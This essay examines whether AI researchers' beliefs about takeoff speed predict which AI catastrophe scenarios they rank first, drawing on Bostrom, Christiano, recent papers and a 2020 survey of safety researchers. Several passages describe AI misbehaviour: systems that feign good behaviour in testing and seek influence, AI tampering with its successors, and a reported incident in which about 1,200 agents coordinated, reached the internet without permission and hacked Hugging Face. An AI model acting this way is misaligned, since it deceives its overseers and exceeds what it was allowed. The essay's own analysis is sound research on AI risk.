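# Do AI researchers' takeoff beliefs predict which AI risks they put first? The survey evidence

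## What takeoff speed and risk scenarios mean, and how surveys ask about them

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, for example over decades or over a weekend. Many people who follow the debate about advanced AI assume that a researcher's view of takeoff speed determines which dangers the researcher puts first. They expect someone who predicts a sudden advance to worry most about one AI system with the wrong goals, and someone who predicts a slower one to worry more about many competing systems, war, deliberate abuse or social decay. Surveys are the obvious way to check whether researchers' beliefs follow this pattern.

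If takeoff beliefs drive researchers' priorities, funders should expect a change in those beliefs to move attention and money from one kind of risk to another. Otherwise, winning an argument about takeoff will change few people's research plans. Such a change in beliefs may already be under way. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how, in early 2026, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research makes AI progress much faster. The year before, the mood had been sceptical even about AI reaching human level soon.

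### How fast, how soon, how smooth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano focused on economic growth. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many groups. It counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades.

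The two definitions can classify the same future differently. Suppose AI below human level doubles world output over four years, and a later system then goes from human level to vastly superhuman in a week. That takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Or suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence over three years inside a few laboratories, with little effect on the economy, and output then doubles within months. That is moderate for Bostrom and fast for Christiano. If a survey asks about "fast takeoff" without defining it, respondents will answer using different definitions.

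How long takeoff lasts also depends on how its start and end are defined. The 2023 essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and becomes clearly superhuman within a year after that. Takeoff in this forecast lasts up to about four years if measured from the 20% point, but at most a year if measured from the 100% point. The point at which AI reaches "human-level" is also unclear. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, warns that AI could do well at software engineering and still lag by many years on the messy, long-running work that AI research also needs. Definitions of the endpoint vary too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind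 report, set it at a system that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years.

Takeoff speed is a separate question from timelines, which are forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. People who expect it late can still expect a fast takeoff. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), thinks that today's language models will never reach human level and that some new, more brain-like kind of AI will, "probably 5 to 25 years" from now. Once that new kind of AI stops looking irrelevant, he expects superintelligence within 0 to 2 years, after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He gives the arrival date much less weight than the takeoff, remarking that 5 years versus 25 is not terribly relevant to decisions.

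The philosopher Toby Ord comes nearest to the opposite pairing, in which AI arrives soon but takeoff is slow. He fits it only partly, because he wants a portfolio of work that holds up whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) arrives next year or after 2040. He thinks self-improving AI probably will not cause an intelligence explosion, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He pictures a gradual loop in which thousands of researchers work alongside AI systems, and the AI takes on coding and simple experiments first.

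Forecasters who work on both AI timelines and takeoff speed tend to treat them as separate questions. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) lists them as two things to monitor, and Genewein and colleagues study progress beyond human-level AI without taking a position on when it begins. Beliefs about the two may still be correlated in a population, though the direction isn't obvious. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* notes that Christiano, who popularised the phrase "slow takeoff", happened to expect both a later arrival and a smoother takeoff. The essay offers a weak guess that a smooth takeoff would take less calendar time, because AI at each stage helps to build the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. A survey question about arrival dates is therefore a poor substitute for one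 about takeoff.

That essay also objects that "slow" has come to mean "smooth". A takeoff can be very fast without a discontinuity, which is a sudden jump above the trend of past progress. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is perfectly continuous but very steep. In exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, which Genewein and colleagues discuss as one possible result of AI speeding up AI research, the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. If ability follows 1/(1 − t/10), with t in years, it doubles in five years, doubles again in two and a half, then in one and a quarter. It passes every finite level before year ten without ever jumping. Real systems run into limits, and the curve bends into an S, typically far before that point, according to the DeepMind report. A fast takeoff doesn't require AI to speed up AI research,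 and Byrnes expects a sharp one even without that feedback loop.

### Names for what could go wrong

Misaligned AI takeover means that AI systems with goals people did not intend gain control of the future. In the single-system version, one AI does this alone, which requires a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Byrnes defines this advantage as the AI's ability to crush or co-opt all competition by itself, if it chose to. An AI with such an advantage might not take over. It might instead secure the world's data centres against other dangerous AIs and then delete itself. In AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize or keep lasting power.

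A multipolar scenario is a future in which many AI systems, or many actors equipped with AI, compete and none dominates. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, suggests that such futures are likely to be safer than those with a single dominant system, because humans are less likely to lose their power in them. However, AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* lists destructive competition among its routes to disaster, because competition rewards whatever behaviour survives, even if no party wants it. Respondents who expect a multipolar future may therefore fear it or welcome it, so surveys need to ask about both the outcome they expect and how they view it.

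Misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI, such as forging video to disrupt an election. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and competition, rather than from a single accident or malicious act. The idea comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which illustrates it with nuclear deterrence. If AI lets one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state may fear that it could no longer retaliate after an attack, which puts it under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. This raises the risk of war even if both states are acting defensively and every AI system is working as designed.

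These categories overlap, which is a problem when a survey asks people to divide probability among them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which at first looked like an accident caused by a brittle vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Competitive pressure was therefore a structural cause of the accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also treats structural risks as overlapping with accidents and misuse. The same ambiguity would arise if a company in a race released a misaligned system too early and the system took over. One respondent might classify this as misaligned takeover and another as structural risk, even if they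 agreed about every event.

Some risk categories leave speed open, while others include it in their definitions. AI Impacts treats control of the future by malign AI as one scenario with fast and slow versions, so choosing it doesn't reveal a respondent's view on takeoff. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which is one abrupt large-scale event, from an accumulative one, in which smaller AI-related harms weaken society's resilience until a shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. If a survey offered those two hypotheses as its options, the answers would partly measure expectations about speed, so some correlation with takeoff beliefs would be true by definition. Words like "quickly" or "gradually" in a scenario description can cause the same problem, so the wording of the five scenarios in a 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers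 needs to be checked for it.

### Total risk, scenario share and priority

Even with clean categories, survey questions can measure three different quantities. Total risk is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. AI Impacts gives a similar figure on its scenarios page, last revised in July 2024. The median machine-learning researcher in one of its large surveys appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10%, across different wordings of the question. A scenario share is the probability a respondent gives to one risk scenario, assuming that an AI-caused catastrophe has happened. Priority is how much effort or money a respondent thinks a risk should get. It depends on how probable the risk is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how far extra work would reduce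 it.

Multiplying total risk by a scenario's share of it gives the probability of that disaster. To set priorities, a respondent must also judge how far extra spending would reduce the danger. Suppose two researchers, Ada and Boris, each advise a donor with $10 million to spend.

| | Ada | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 20% | 4% |
| Scenario share: misaligned takeover | 50% | 50% |
| Scenario share: misuse | 10% | 10% |
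| Probability of catastrophe by misaligned takeover | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of catastrophe by misuse | 2% | 0.4% |
| Fraction of misaligned-takeover risk that $10 million removes | 1% | 5% |
| Fraction of misuse risk that $10 million removes | 10% | 5% |
| Gain from funding work on misaligned takeover | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| Gain from funding work on misuse | 0.20 points | 0.02 points |

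Ada and Boris give identical scenario shares, but their estimates of total risk differ fivefold. They also give the donor opposite advice, because Ada thinks that many people already work on misalignment and hardly anyone works on misuse. They would therefore agree in a survey of scenario shares but disagree in a survey of funding priorities.

The common assumption about takeoff concerns how people divide risk among scenarios and which scenarios they prioritize. It isn't directly about total risk. If a survey found that believers in a fast takeoff give a higher probability of catastrophe, that wouldn't test the assumption, because those respondents might consider every scenario more likely, in the same proportions as everyone else.

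### Why group medians cannot settle it

Published surveys mostly report a median or a percentage for each question. Suppose a survey of 100 researchers finds that 40 expect a fast takeoff and 60 a slow one, and that 50 put misaligned takeover first among the risks. Any of the following could produce those figures.

| Fast-takeoff researchers who put misaligned takeover first | Slow-takeoff researchers who put it first | Link between the beliefs |
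|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 10 of 60 | Strong, as commonly assumed |
| 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | None |
| 0 of 40 | 50 of 60 | Strong, in the opposite direction |

The headline numbers are the same in every row. Medians don't show the difference between the rows either, because a median gives the middle of one list of answers and leaves out who gave which answer.

Repeating the survey later gives only limited help in showing whether changes in takeoff beliefs lead to changes in risk priorities. If more researchers expected a fast takeoff in 2027 than in 2025, and more also put misaligned takeover first, people may have changed their priorities after changing their minds about takeoff. But newcomers to the field may have brought both beliefs with them, or one event may have changed some researchers' views on takeoff and other researchers' priorities.

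To tell these cases apart, a survey team has to ask the same people both questions and publish a cross-tabulation, a table showing how answers to one question vary with answers to the other. The table would show whether takeoff beliefs and risk priorities are linked, but not which influences the other, since a researcher who already fears misaligned AI may find fast-takeoff arguments easier to believe. The known published surveys don't include such a table for takeoff speed and risk scenarios, so any link has to be inferred from related questions.

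## Three views on how takeoff speed bears on which risks come first

Three views of how takeoff speed affects AI risk predict different patterns of survey answers. On the single-system view, which is common, a fast takeoff makes takeover by one misaligned AI more likely relative to the other risks, and a slow takeoff makes it less so. On the power-concentration view, a fast takeoff also makes it more likely that a few people will use AI to seize power. On the equal-shares view, a faster takeoff either raises all the risks together or hardly matters, so each scenario's share of the total risk need not change.

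### One misaligned system or many

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares how long takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of its nearest rival. Suppose the rival is six months behind. In a one-week takeoff, the leader has a superintelligent system before the rival's takeoff begins, whereas in a ten-year takeoff the two projects overlap for nine and a half years and others have time to join them. According to a 2020 blog summary of the book, a machine that reaches strong superintelligence months before any other may have enough time to deal with every potential rival. It could then establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power that makes the world's most important decisions.

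If a singleton lacks good goals, there is no AI of similar ability to stop it, and its makers have had no time to notice the fault and fix it. Someone who expects a fast takeoff therefore has a reason to care most about the goals of the first very capable system.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano traced much of the disagreement to what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. He expected weaker AI to have already transformed the world by then. As he understood them, believers in a fast takeoff pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the world Christiano expected, many companies, governments and armies already rely on AI when the first superhuman system appears. States have had time to build AI weapons and react to one another's, and criminals have had time to obtain capable models. A lone AI would also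 find it harder to take over, because it would face other AI systems nearly as capable.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes, in two parts, how people might lose control in a world like this. In the first part, machine learning helps people reach goals they can measure much more than goals they can't. For example, a police force can measure reported crime, but people want less actual crime. AI systems that optimise the measure eventually push it down by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice and improve the measures. As the systems grow more complex, people have to hand this work to AI as well, and that AI also pursues measurable goals. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

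In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence, and they score well in training because that is a good way to gain it. Testers who reward systems for seeming well behaved also reward the ones that are pretending. These systems stay useful and seem harmless until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and afterwards people cannot get rid of the systems that remain. This catastrophe is sudden even though the takeoff was slow, so a respondent who expects a slow takeoff may still expect a sudden catastrophe.

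Both parts assume that people already use AI across the economy. Christiano thinks this becomes less likely the faster takeoff goes. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the picture he was arguing against, in which one powerful AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Christiano is the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, so his view is good evidence that the link makes sense to people on both sides of the takeoff debate.

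Anyone who predicts a slow AI catastrophe has to explain why companies and governments would keep deploying dangerous systems through years of trouble and small disasters. A takeover within days needs no such explanation, because people would have little time to respond. The usual explanation is competition, since anyone who stops falls behind economically or militarily. How convincing this is depends on which precedent one has in mind. States have refrained from using nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although an early user might have gained a temporary advantage. But emissions kept rising after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and even after they began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s. Someone who finds the nuclear precedent more apt may expect a slow takeoff and still think slow catastrophes unlikely.

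AI also needs to do less to gain control in slow scenarios. A system that takes over from inside a laboratory must start with almost nothing and defeat everyone, whereas systems that already run factories, drones and payment networks start from a much stronger position. If people have handed over enough decisions, these systems don't need to seize power.

### Where speed and the number of systems come apart

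The single-system view holds only if fast takeoffs tend to produce one dominant system and slow takeoffs tend to produce many. In some plausible scenarios, neither happens.

In the "flash economy", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, a fast takeoff ends in a misaligned takeover by many systems. A breakthrough lets several AI systems become superintelligent over a few months, which is unprecedentedly fast but slow enough for developers to share or leak the technology, so no single group monopolises it. Each system comes to run a large part of an industry, with a goal like maximising production. In the first year people enjoy free housing and food. By the second they depend on the machine economy and can't oppose it, and eventually it uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen they need.

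In the opposite case, takeoff is gradual but one project still gets far ahead. Bostrom, the author most closely associated with the single-system picture, allowed for this. According to the blog summary, he expected machine intelligence to rise exponentially after a crossover point, which makes it more likely that the leading project gains a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff. A companion post on *Superintelligence*'s chapter about multipolar outcomes adds that a world of many superintelligences might not last, because a second technological transition could later enable one of them to dominate.

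The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) also argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff, and put the chance at 30% or more. If AI makes technology advance a hundred times faster, a one-year lead would equal a century of progress at the old rate, and few defences would hold against an opponent that far ahead. On the opposing view, as he described it, progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with technology spreading through trade and theft and coalitions forming against any frontrunner.

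The argument is weakest in assuming that someone could still get a one-year lead. If spying, hiring and copying also ran a hundred times faster, staying a year ahead would be as hard as staying a century ahead is today. Kokotajlo came to think that a key argument in his piece was flawed, and in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he revised it and advised against including the original in a collection of the year's best posts. AI would probably speed up the spread of results through human institutions, but by less than it speeds up research. In that case, a faster takeoff would make a single winner more likely, though nobody knows well by how much.

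| | One system or project dominates | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in ability | Bostrom's singleton after a fast takeoff | Critch's flash economy |
| No sudden jump | Kokotajlo's leading project | Christiano's two-part failure |

On the single-system view, therefore, most of the probability lies in the top-left and bottom-right cells.

### The people who get there first

A fast takeoff happens inside a company or government programme, whose leaders might be able to control the result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument about what those leaders could do with it. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped write the paper, as did senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

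Their mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better at AI research enlarge the workforce doing it, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. Once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The process has already begun. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

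Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on diminishing returns, because each advance tends to be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a number called the returns to research effort, written r. It applies once AI does all the research:

- If r is below 1, diminishing returns win and progress fades.
- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate.
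- If r is above 1, the growing workforce wins and progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

Historical data from three subfields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Both are big assumptions. Developers may run short of computing power for experiments, and training runs for the biggest models can take three months or more. The paper treats the evidence as preliminary and in places mixed.

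The loop could run inside one organisation because it needs only software. New chips require years of manufacturing and construction, which involve many firms and are hard to hide. A developer can run a better algorithm on its existing computers almost at once. In a September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson (2024) guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, which would leave a lot of room for one company to advance on its own.

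If one company is six months ahead of another at today's pace, it leads by half a year of progress. If both later work ten times as fast and the gap is still six months, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at today's pace. If the leader automates its research first, the gap also widens until the other company does the same. A lead that matters little in an ordinary technology race could become impossible to close.

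Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power fail once one actor can plan and act far better than everyone else. A state that starts with a modest military lead over its rivals might come out of an intelligence explosion with a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Rivals who expect this may threaten or launch an attack before it happens. Within a state, people with privileged or secret access to the best AI could use it to sway key decision-makers.

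In the longer run, automation could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Here the September 2026 paper cites *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought. Davidson co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent. Coups ordinarily need soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the government running, and these people can refuse. If AI systems do their work, whoever controls the systems can do without most of these people. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, discusses the related possibility of a "snap coup", in which an engineer or a hacker might gain control of a government by planting a hidden means of control in the AI it depends on.

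The power-concentration view shares most of its premises with the single-system view. In both, a short takeoff produces one winner, but they differ on whether that winner is the AI or the people who built it, which depends on whether the AI does what those people want. Amadori and colleagues found this split in the public statements of AI experts. Experts who hold what they call the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, while those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. The two camps largely agree about the pace of AI progress but disagree about whether developers will learn to control superintelligence in time.

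The study is based on interpreting quotations rather than a poll, and by its own account many experts hedge between doctrines. Still, it offers a specific reason the common assumption could be wrong. Two people with the same view of takeoff can put different risks first because they disagree about alignment.

It is less clear how much the risk of power concentration depends on takeoff speed. A government could automate its army and civil service over thirty years and end up needing people's consent just as little as if it had done so quickly. Speed matters mainly because laws and institutions take years to build, and a slow takeoff gives people a chance to build them. The spread of technology could also keep any lead small. The September 2026 paper cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. At ten times today's pace, though, a four-month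 lead would equal more than three years of progress at the current rate. It is uncertain whether the lag would stay at four months, and Kokotajlo's argument has the same problem.

### Speed as a danger multiplier, or a side issue

Much of what Chan and colleagues say about an intelligence explosion applies to every risk at once. They say it would bring forward biological attacks, cyberattacks, job disruption and loss of control over AI, leaving less time to prepare for any of them. In interviews, some researchers have likewise described automated AI research as a risk that amplifies others. Suppose someone gives misaligned takeover a probability of 4%, human takeover 2% and war 2%. If a faster takeoff doubles all three, total risk rises from 8% to 16%, but each scenario's share of the total stays the same, at 50%, 25% and 25%.

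But the shares stay constant only if every risk grows by the same proportion, and the paper gives a reason to doubt that. In cyberspace, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. AI could also speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. On that reasoning, a faster takeoff would raise the share of biological misuse relative to cyberattacks, even if it made every risk worse.

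The risk of losing control may also grow faster than the other risks. When AI does the research, people lose the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems, and a misaligned system could tamper with its successors. Competitors also have a reason to drop human oversight, since waiting for approval would slow research to human speed. Chan and colleagues point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If something similar happened on a far larger scale, survey respondents might disagree about whether one system or many had taken over.

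Others think speed makes little difference to the outcome. The page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls a fast takeoff decently likely but unnecessary to the book's argument. The argument requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world. The chance of a fast takeoff means only that people must act soon. Someone who accepts this would give misaligned takeover a share close to 100% whether takeoff is fast or slow, so their takeoff beliefs could hardly change that share.

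Christiano partly shares this view. He thinks a fast takeoff would look more like the single-system picture, with problems occurring inside an AI laboratory rather than across the world, but he considers the basic problems essentially the same at either speed. So his description of the likely catastrophe depends on takeoff speed, but his view of which technical problem to solve may not. In a survey, the shares he assigns to different scenarios could vary with takeoff speed even if his research priorities did not.

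There is also no agreement that a faster takeoff is more dangerous overall. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* collects arguments on both sides. A slow takeoff lets researchers experiment with weaker systems before any can cause an existential catastrophe. But it may also lead them to take many small steps without weighing the danger of each. A fast takeoff might instead have a clear threshold, like switching on a particle collider, at which others could demand a halt. The post suggests that people would probably stop such a project if the case against it were clear and hard to dismiss.

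In a fast takeoff, a well-aligned AI would only have to be capable enough to stop humans from building a dangerous one, but in a slow takeoff it might have to compete with misaligned systems that companies had already deployed.

The most specific reply to the single-system view concerns gradual disempowerment, the idea that people lose control by handing it over bit by bit. Amadori and colleagues describe AI systematically replacing people in economic, political and social roles. In a competitive field such as the military, decision-makers may delegate to AI because they fear falling behind less hesitant rivals. "Gradual" describes how power passes to AI, which may happen long after the AI became capable, so gradual disempowerment doesn't necessarily imply a slow takeoff.

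People can lose control to AI slowly even after a fast takeoff. Suppose AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman in a few days, which is fast by Bostrom's definition, and it does what its users ask. Firms that replace their managers with AI then take business from firms that don't, and over the next twenty years banks, ministries and armies hand control to AI too. Astral Codex Ten's *tales of takeover in ccf world* starts from a similar combination, drawn from Davidson's forecasting work, in which takeoff is continuous but fast and people hand control of large parts of the economy to millions of nearly human-level AI assistants.

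A defender of the single-system view can answer that gradual disempowerment could follow only if the first superintelligence refrained from taking over or was unable to. That seems right, and it means gradual disempowerment could be less likely after a fast takeoff than after a slow one. It would still be possible, though, so it is not by definition evidence of a slow takeoff. Respondents could reasonably disagree about how much less likely it becomes as takeoff speed increases.

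Finally, priorities may follow from beliefs unrelated to takeoff speed, such as how hard alignment is or what kind of work a researcher is good at. In that case, beliefs about speed might be linked to scenario shares without affecting how people want to spend money.

### What each view predicts

The table shows how the answers of respondents who expect a faster takeoff should differ from those of other respondents. A plus means a higher figure, a minus a lower one, and a zero no difference.

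| | Single-system view | Power-concentration view | Equal-shares view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share: one misaligned AI takes over | + | + | 0 |
| Share: AI-enabled human takeover | − | + | 0 |
| Share: gradual loss of control to many systems | − | − | 0 |
| Share: war | − | unclear | 0 |
| Share: other misuse | − | − | 0 |
| Total risk | no prediction | no prediction | + or 0 |

Scenario shares add up to 100%, so a view that raises some must lower others. The effect on war is unclear under the power-concentration view because a short takeoff leaves less time for arms races but gives rivals a stronger motive to strike first. The last cell on total risk has two signs because some holders of the equal-shares view think speed multiplies every risk and others think it is irrelevant.

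A higher share for misaligned takeover among fast-takeoff respondents would count against the equal-shares view, but it wouldn't distinguish between the other two views, whose predictions differ in the row on human takeover. If a survey groups human takeover with terrorism and other misuse, the power-concentration view predicts a rise in human takeover and a fall in the rest of the category. These changes could cancel out, so we could learn very little from a flat result.

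### How large the difference should be

Signs give only the direction. To see how much difference takeoff beliefs should make, suppose that takeover by a single misaligned system has a 50% share of catastrophes after a fast takeoff and a 10% share of catastrophes after a slow one. Let f be the weight that a researcher puts on a fast takeoff. The overall share is then a weighted average:

share = f × 50% + (1 − f) × 10%

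Suppose two researchers both give single-system takeover 50% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow. The one who puts 80% on a fast takeoff gives the scenario 42% overall (40% + 2%), and the one who puts 20% on it gives 18% (10% + 8%). Their takeoff beliefs differ by 60 points, but their shares for the scenario differ by 24. Even if they were certain of opposite takeoffs, their shares would differ by only 40 points (50% versus 10%).

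The weight f has to be the chance of a fast takeoff *given that a catastrophe happened*. A scenario share assumes an AI-caused catastrophe, so the calculation leaves out futures without one. If fast takeoffs are more dangerous than slow ones, they make up a larger fraction of catastrophes than of all possible futures.

Suppose two researchers, Clara and Dev, disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is. Before assuming anything about catastrophe, Clara gives it a 20% chance and Dev gives it 80%. Both think that a fast takeoff leads to catastrophe 30% of the time and a slow one 5% of the time. The table applies each researcher's estimates to 1,000 possible futures.

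| | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with a fast takeoff | 200 | 800 |
| Futures with a slow takeoff | 800 | 200 |
| Catastrophes after a fast takeoff | 60 | 240 |
| Catastrophes after a slow takeoff | 40 | 10 |
| Chance of a fast takeoff, given a catastrophe | 60% | 96% |
| Single-system takeovers after a fast takeoff | 30 | 120 |
| Single-system takeovers after a slow takeoff | 4 | 1 |
| Share of single-system takeover | 34% | 48% |

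Clara thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely, but most of her probability of catastrophe comes from one. Her correct share is therefore 34%, not the 18% she would get by using her 20% probability of a fast takeoff as the weight. The correction shrinks the gap between Clara and Dev from 24 points to about 14, even though both fully accept the single-system view. A survey team that expected the larger gap might wrongly reject the view. If slow takeoffs were more dangerous than fast ones, the correction would instead lower the weight on a fast takeoff, and Dev's would fall below 80%.

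Published statements about takeoff usually give the overall chance of a fast takeoff, not the chance given a catastrophe. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay, Christiano put the overall chance at about one third. Using that as the weight would give a share of 23%. If we used Clara and Dev's estimates of the danger to condition on a catastrophe, the chance would rise to 75% and the share to 40%.

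The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on the 50% and the 10%, which may not be true. A third researcher, Eva, might put only 20% on a fast takeoff given a catastrophe, but give single-system takeover a 70% share after a fast takeoff and 40% after a slow one. Her overall share is 14% + 32% = 46%, higher than the 42% of the researcher who put 80% on fast, even though both believe that a faster takeoff makes a single-system takeover more likely. Comparing their overall shares would suggest the opposite relationship. A survey could avoid this by asking each respondent to divide up the risk twice, once assuming a fast takeoff and once assuming a slow one.

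## What the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers shows

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, June 2021) reports the August 2020 survey that measures scenario shares most directly. The survey went to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Some were independent, and others worked at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. The answers therefore show what specialists in AI risk believed in 2020, but are weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

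### The five scenarios

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened. Respondents then gave a probability for each of these ways it might have come about:

- **"Superintelligence".** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination", and the future contains very little of what we value.
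- **Part 2 of "What failure looks like".** Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Part 1 of "What failure looks like".** AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. This excludes cases in which either of the scenarios above also occurs.
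- **War.** Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without them. The immediate cause is what people deliberately do, for example with nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
- **Misuse.** One or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, other than in a war of the kind just described.
- **Other scenarios.**

The scenarios on the list still overlap despite the two exclusions. Christiano's own version of Part 2 may begin with a war that sets off a cascade of AI failures, so a respondent could reasonably file it under either heading. Several respondents complained about this. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (Clarke, 2021), a retrospective on the survey's design, describes about ten trial runs in which testers filled in the form while thinking aloud. One tester would suggest changing whether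 the scenarios excluded one another, and the next would suggest changing it back.

The misuse category is very broad. It includes both a terrorist group building a superweapon and a dictator using AI to stay in power forever, two risks that should move in opposite directions according to the power-concentration view. Some respondents seem to have put lasting dictatorship under "other". In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin drew on all the written descriptions of "other" scenarios and added a totalitarianism category for some of them. So no single number in the 2020 results represents human takeover.

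### What counted as an AI catastrophe

The definition of the catastrophe was also broad, covering any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. It included disasters that AI caused directly and those that wouldn't have happened without AI as a risk factor. It also included cases where humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

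One reader of the results pointed out that the definition can count a catastrophe as due to AI even if no advanced AI exists. This would happen if nobody had built human-level AI by 2050 and civilisation was destroyed that year by a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Their best guess was that few respondents had thought of them and that the results weren't much distorted, but one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

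Another critic thought it was a bad mistake to cover too much AI and too little AI in one question, because the first might call for halting AI research and the second for funding more of it. The team replied that better decisions about AI would avert the disaster in both cases, and that they wanted to find out what respondents thought would go wrong, not what respondents would do about it.

That defends the logic of the definition, but the critic's worry matters more for connecting the answers to takeoff. The survey's war scenario requires AI to have made the war worse, so a respondent who counted the 2050 war would have to put it under "other". People who expect AI to advance slowly have more reason to worry about disasters that arrive before it can help. A link between slow-takeoff beliefs and a high share for "other" could therefore arise because the definition includes such disasters,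 which hardly anyone has in mind when they talk about AI risk. If the survey team guessed right about what respondents were thinking of, the effect was small.

### How respondents divided the risk

No scenario was clearly ahead in the August 2020 survey. The medians for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15 to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other", because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. For each scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more.

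The similar medians conceal a lot of disagreement. An even split among six options would give each about 17%, but most people's answers were far from even:

| Gave a low probability to at least | 10% or less | 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario | 96% of respondents | 77% |
| Two scenarios | 89% | 51% |
| Three scenarios | 64% | not reported |

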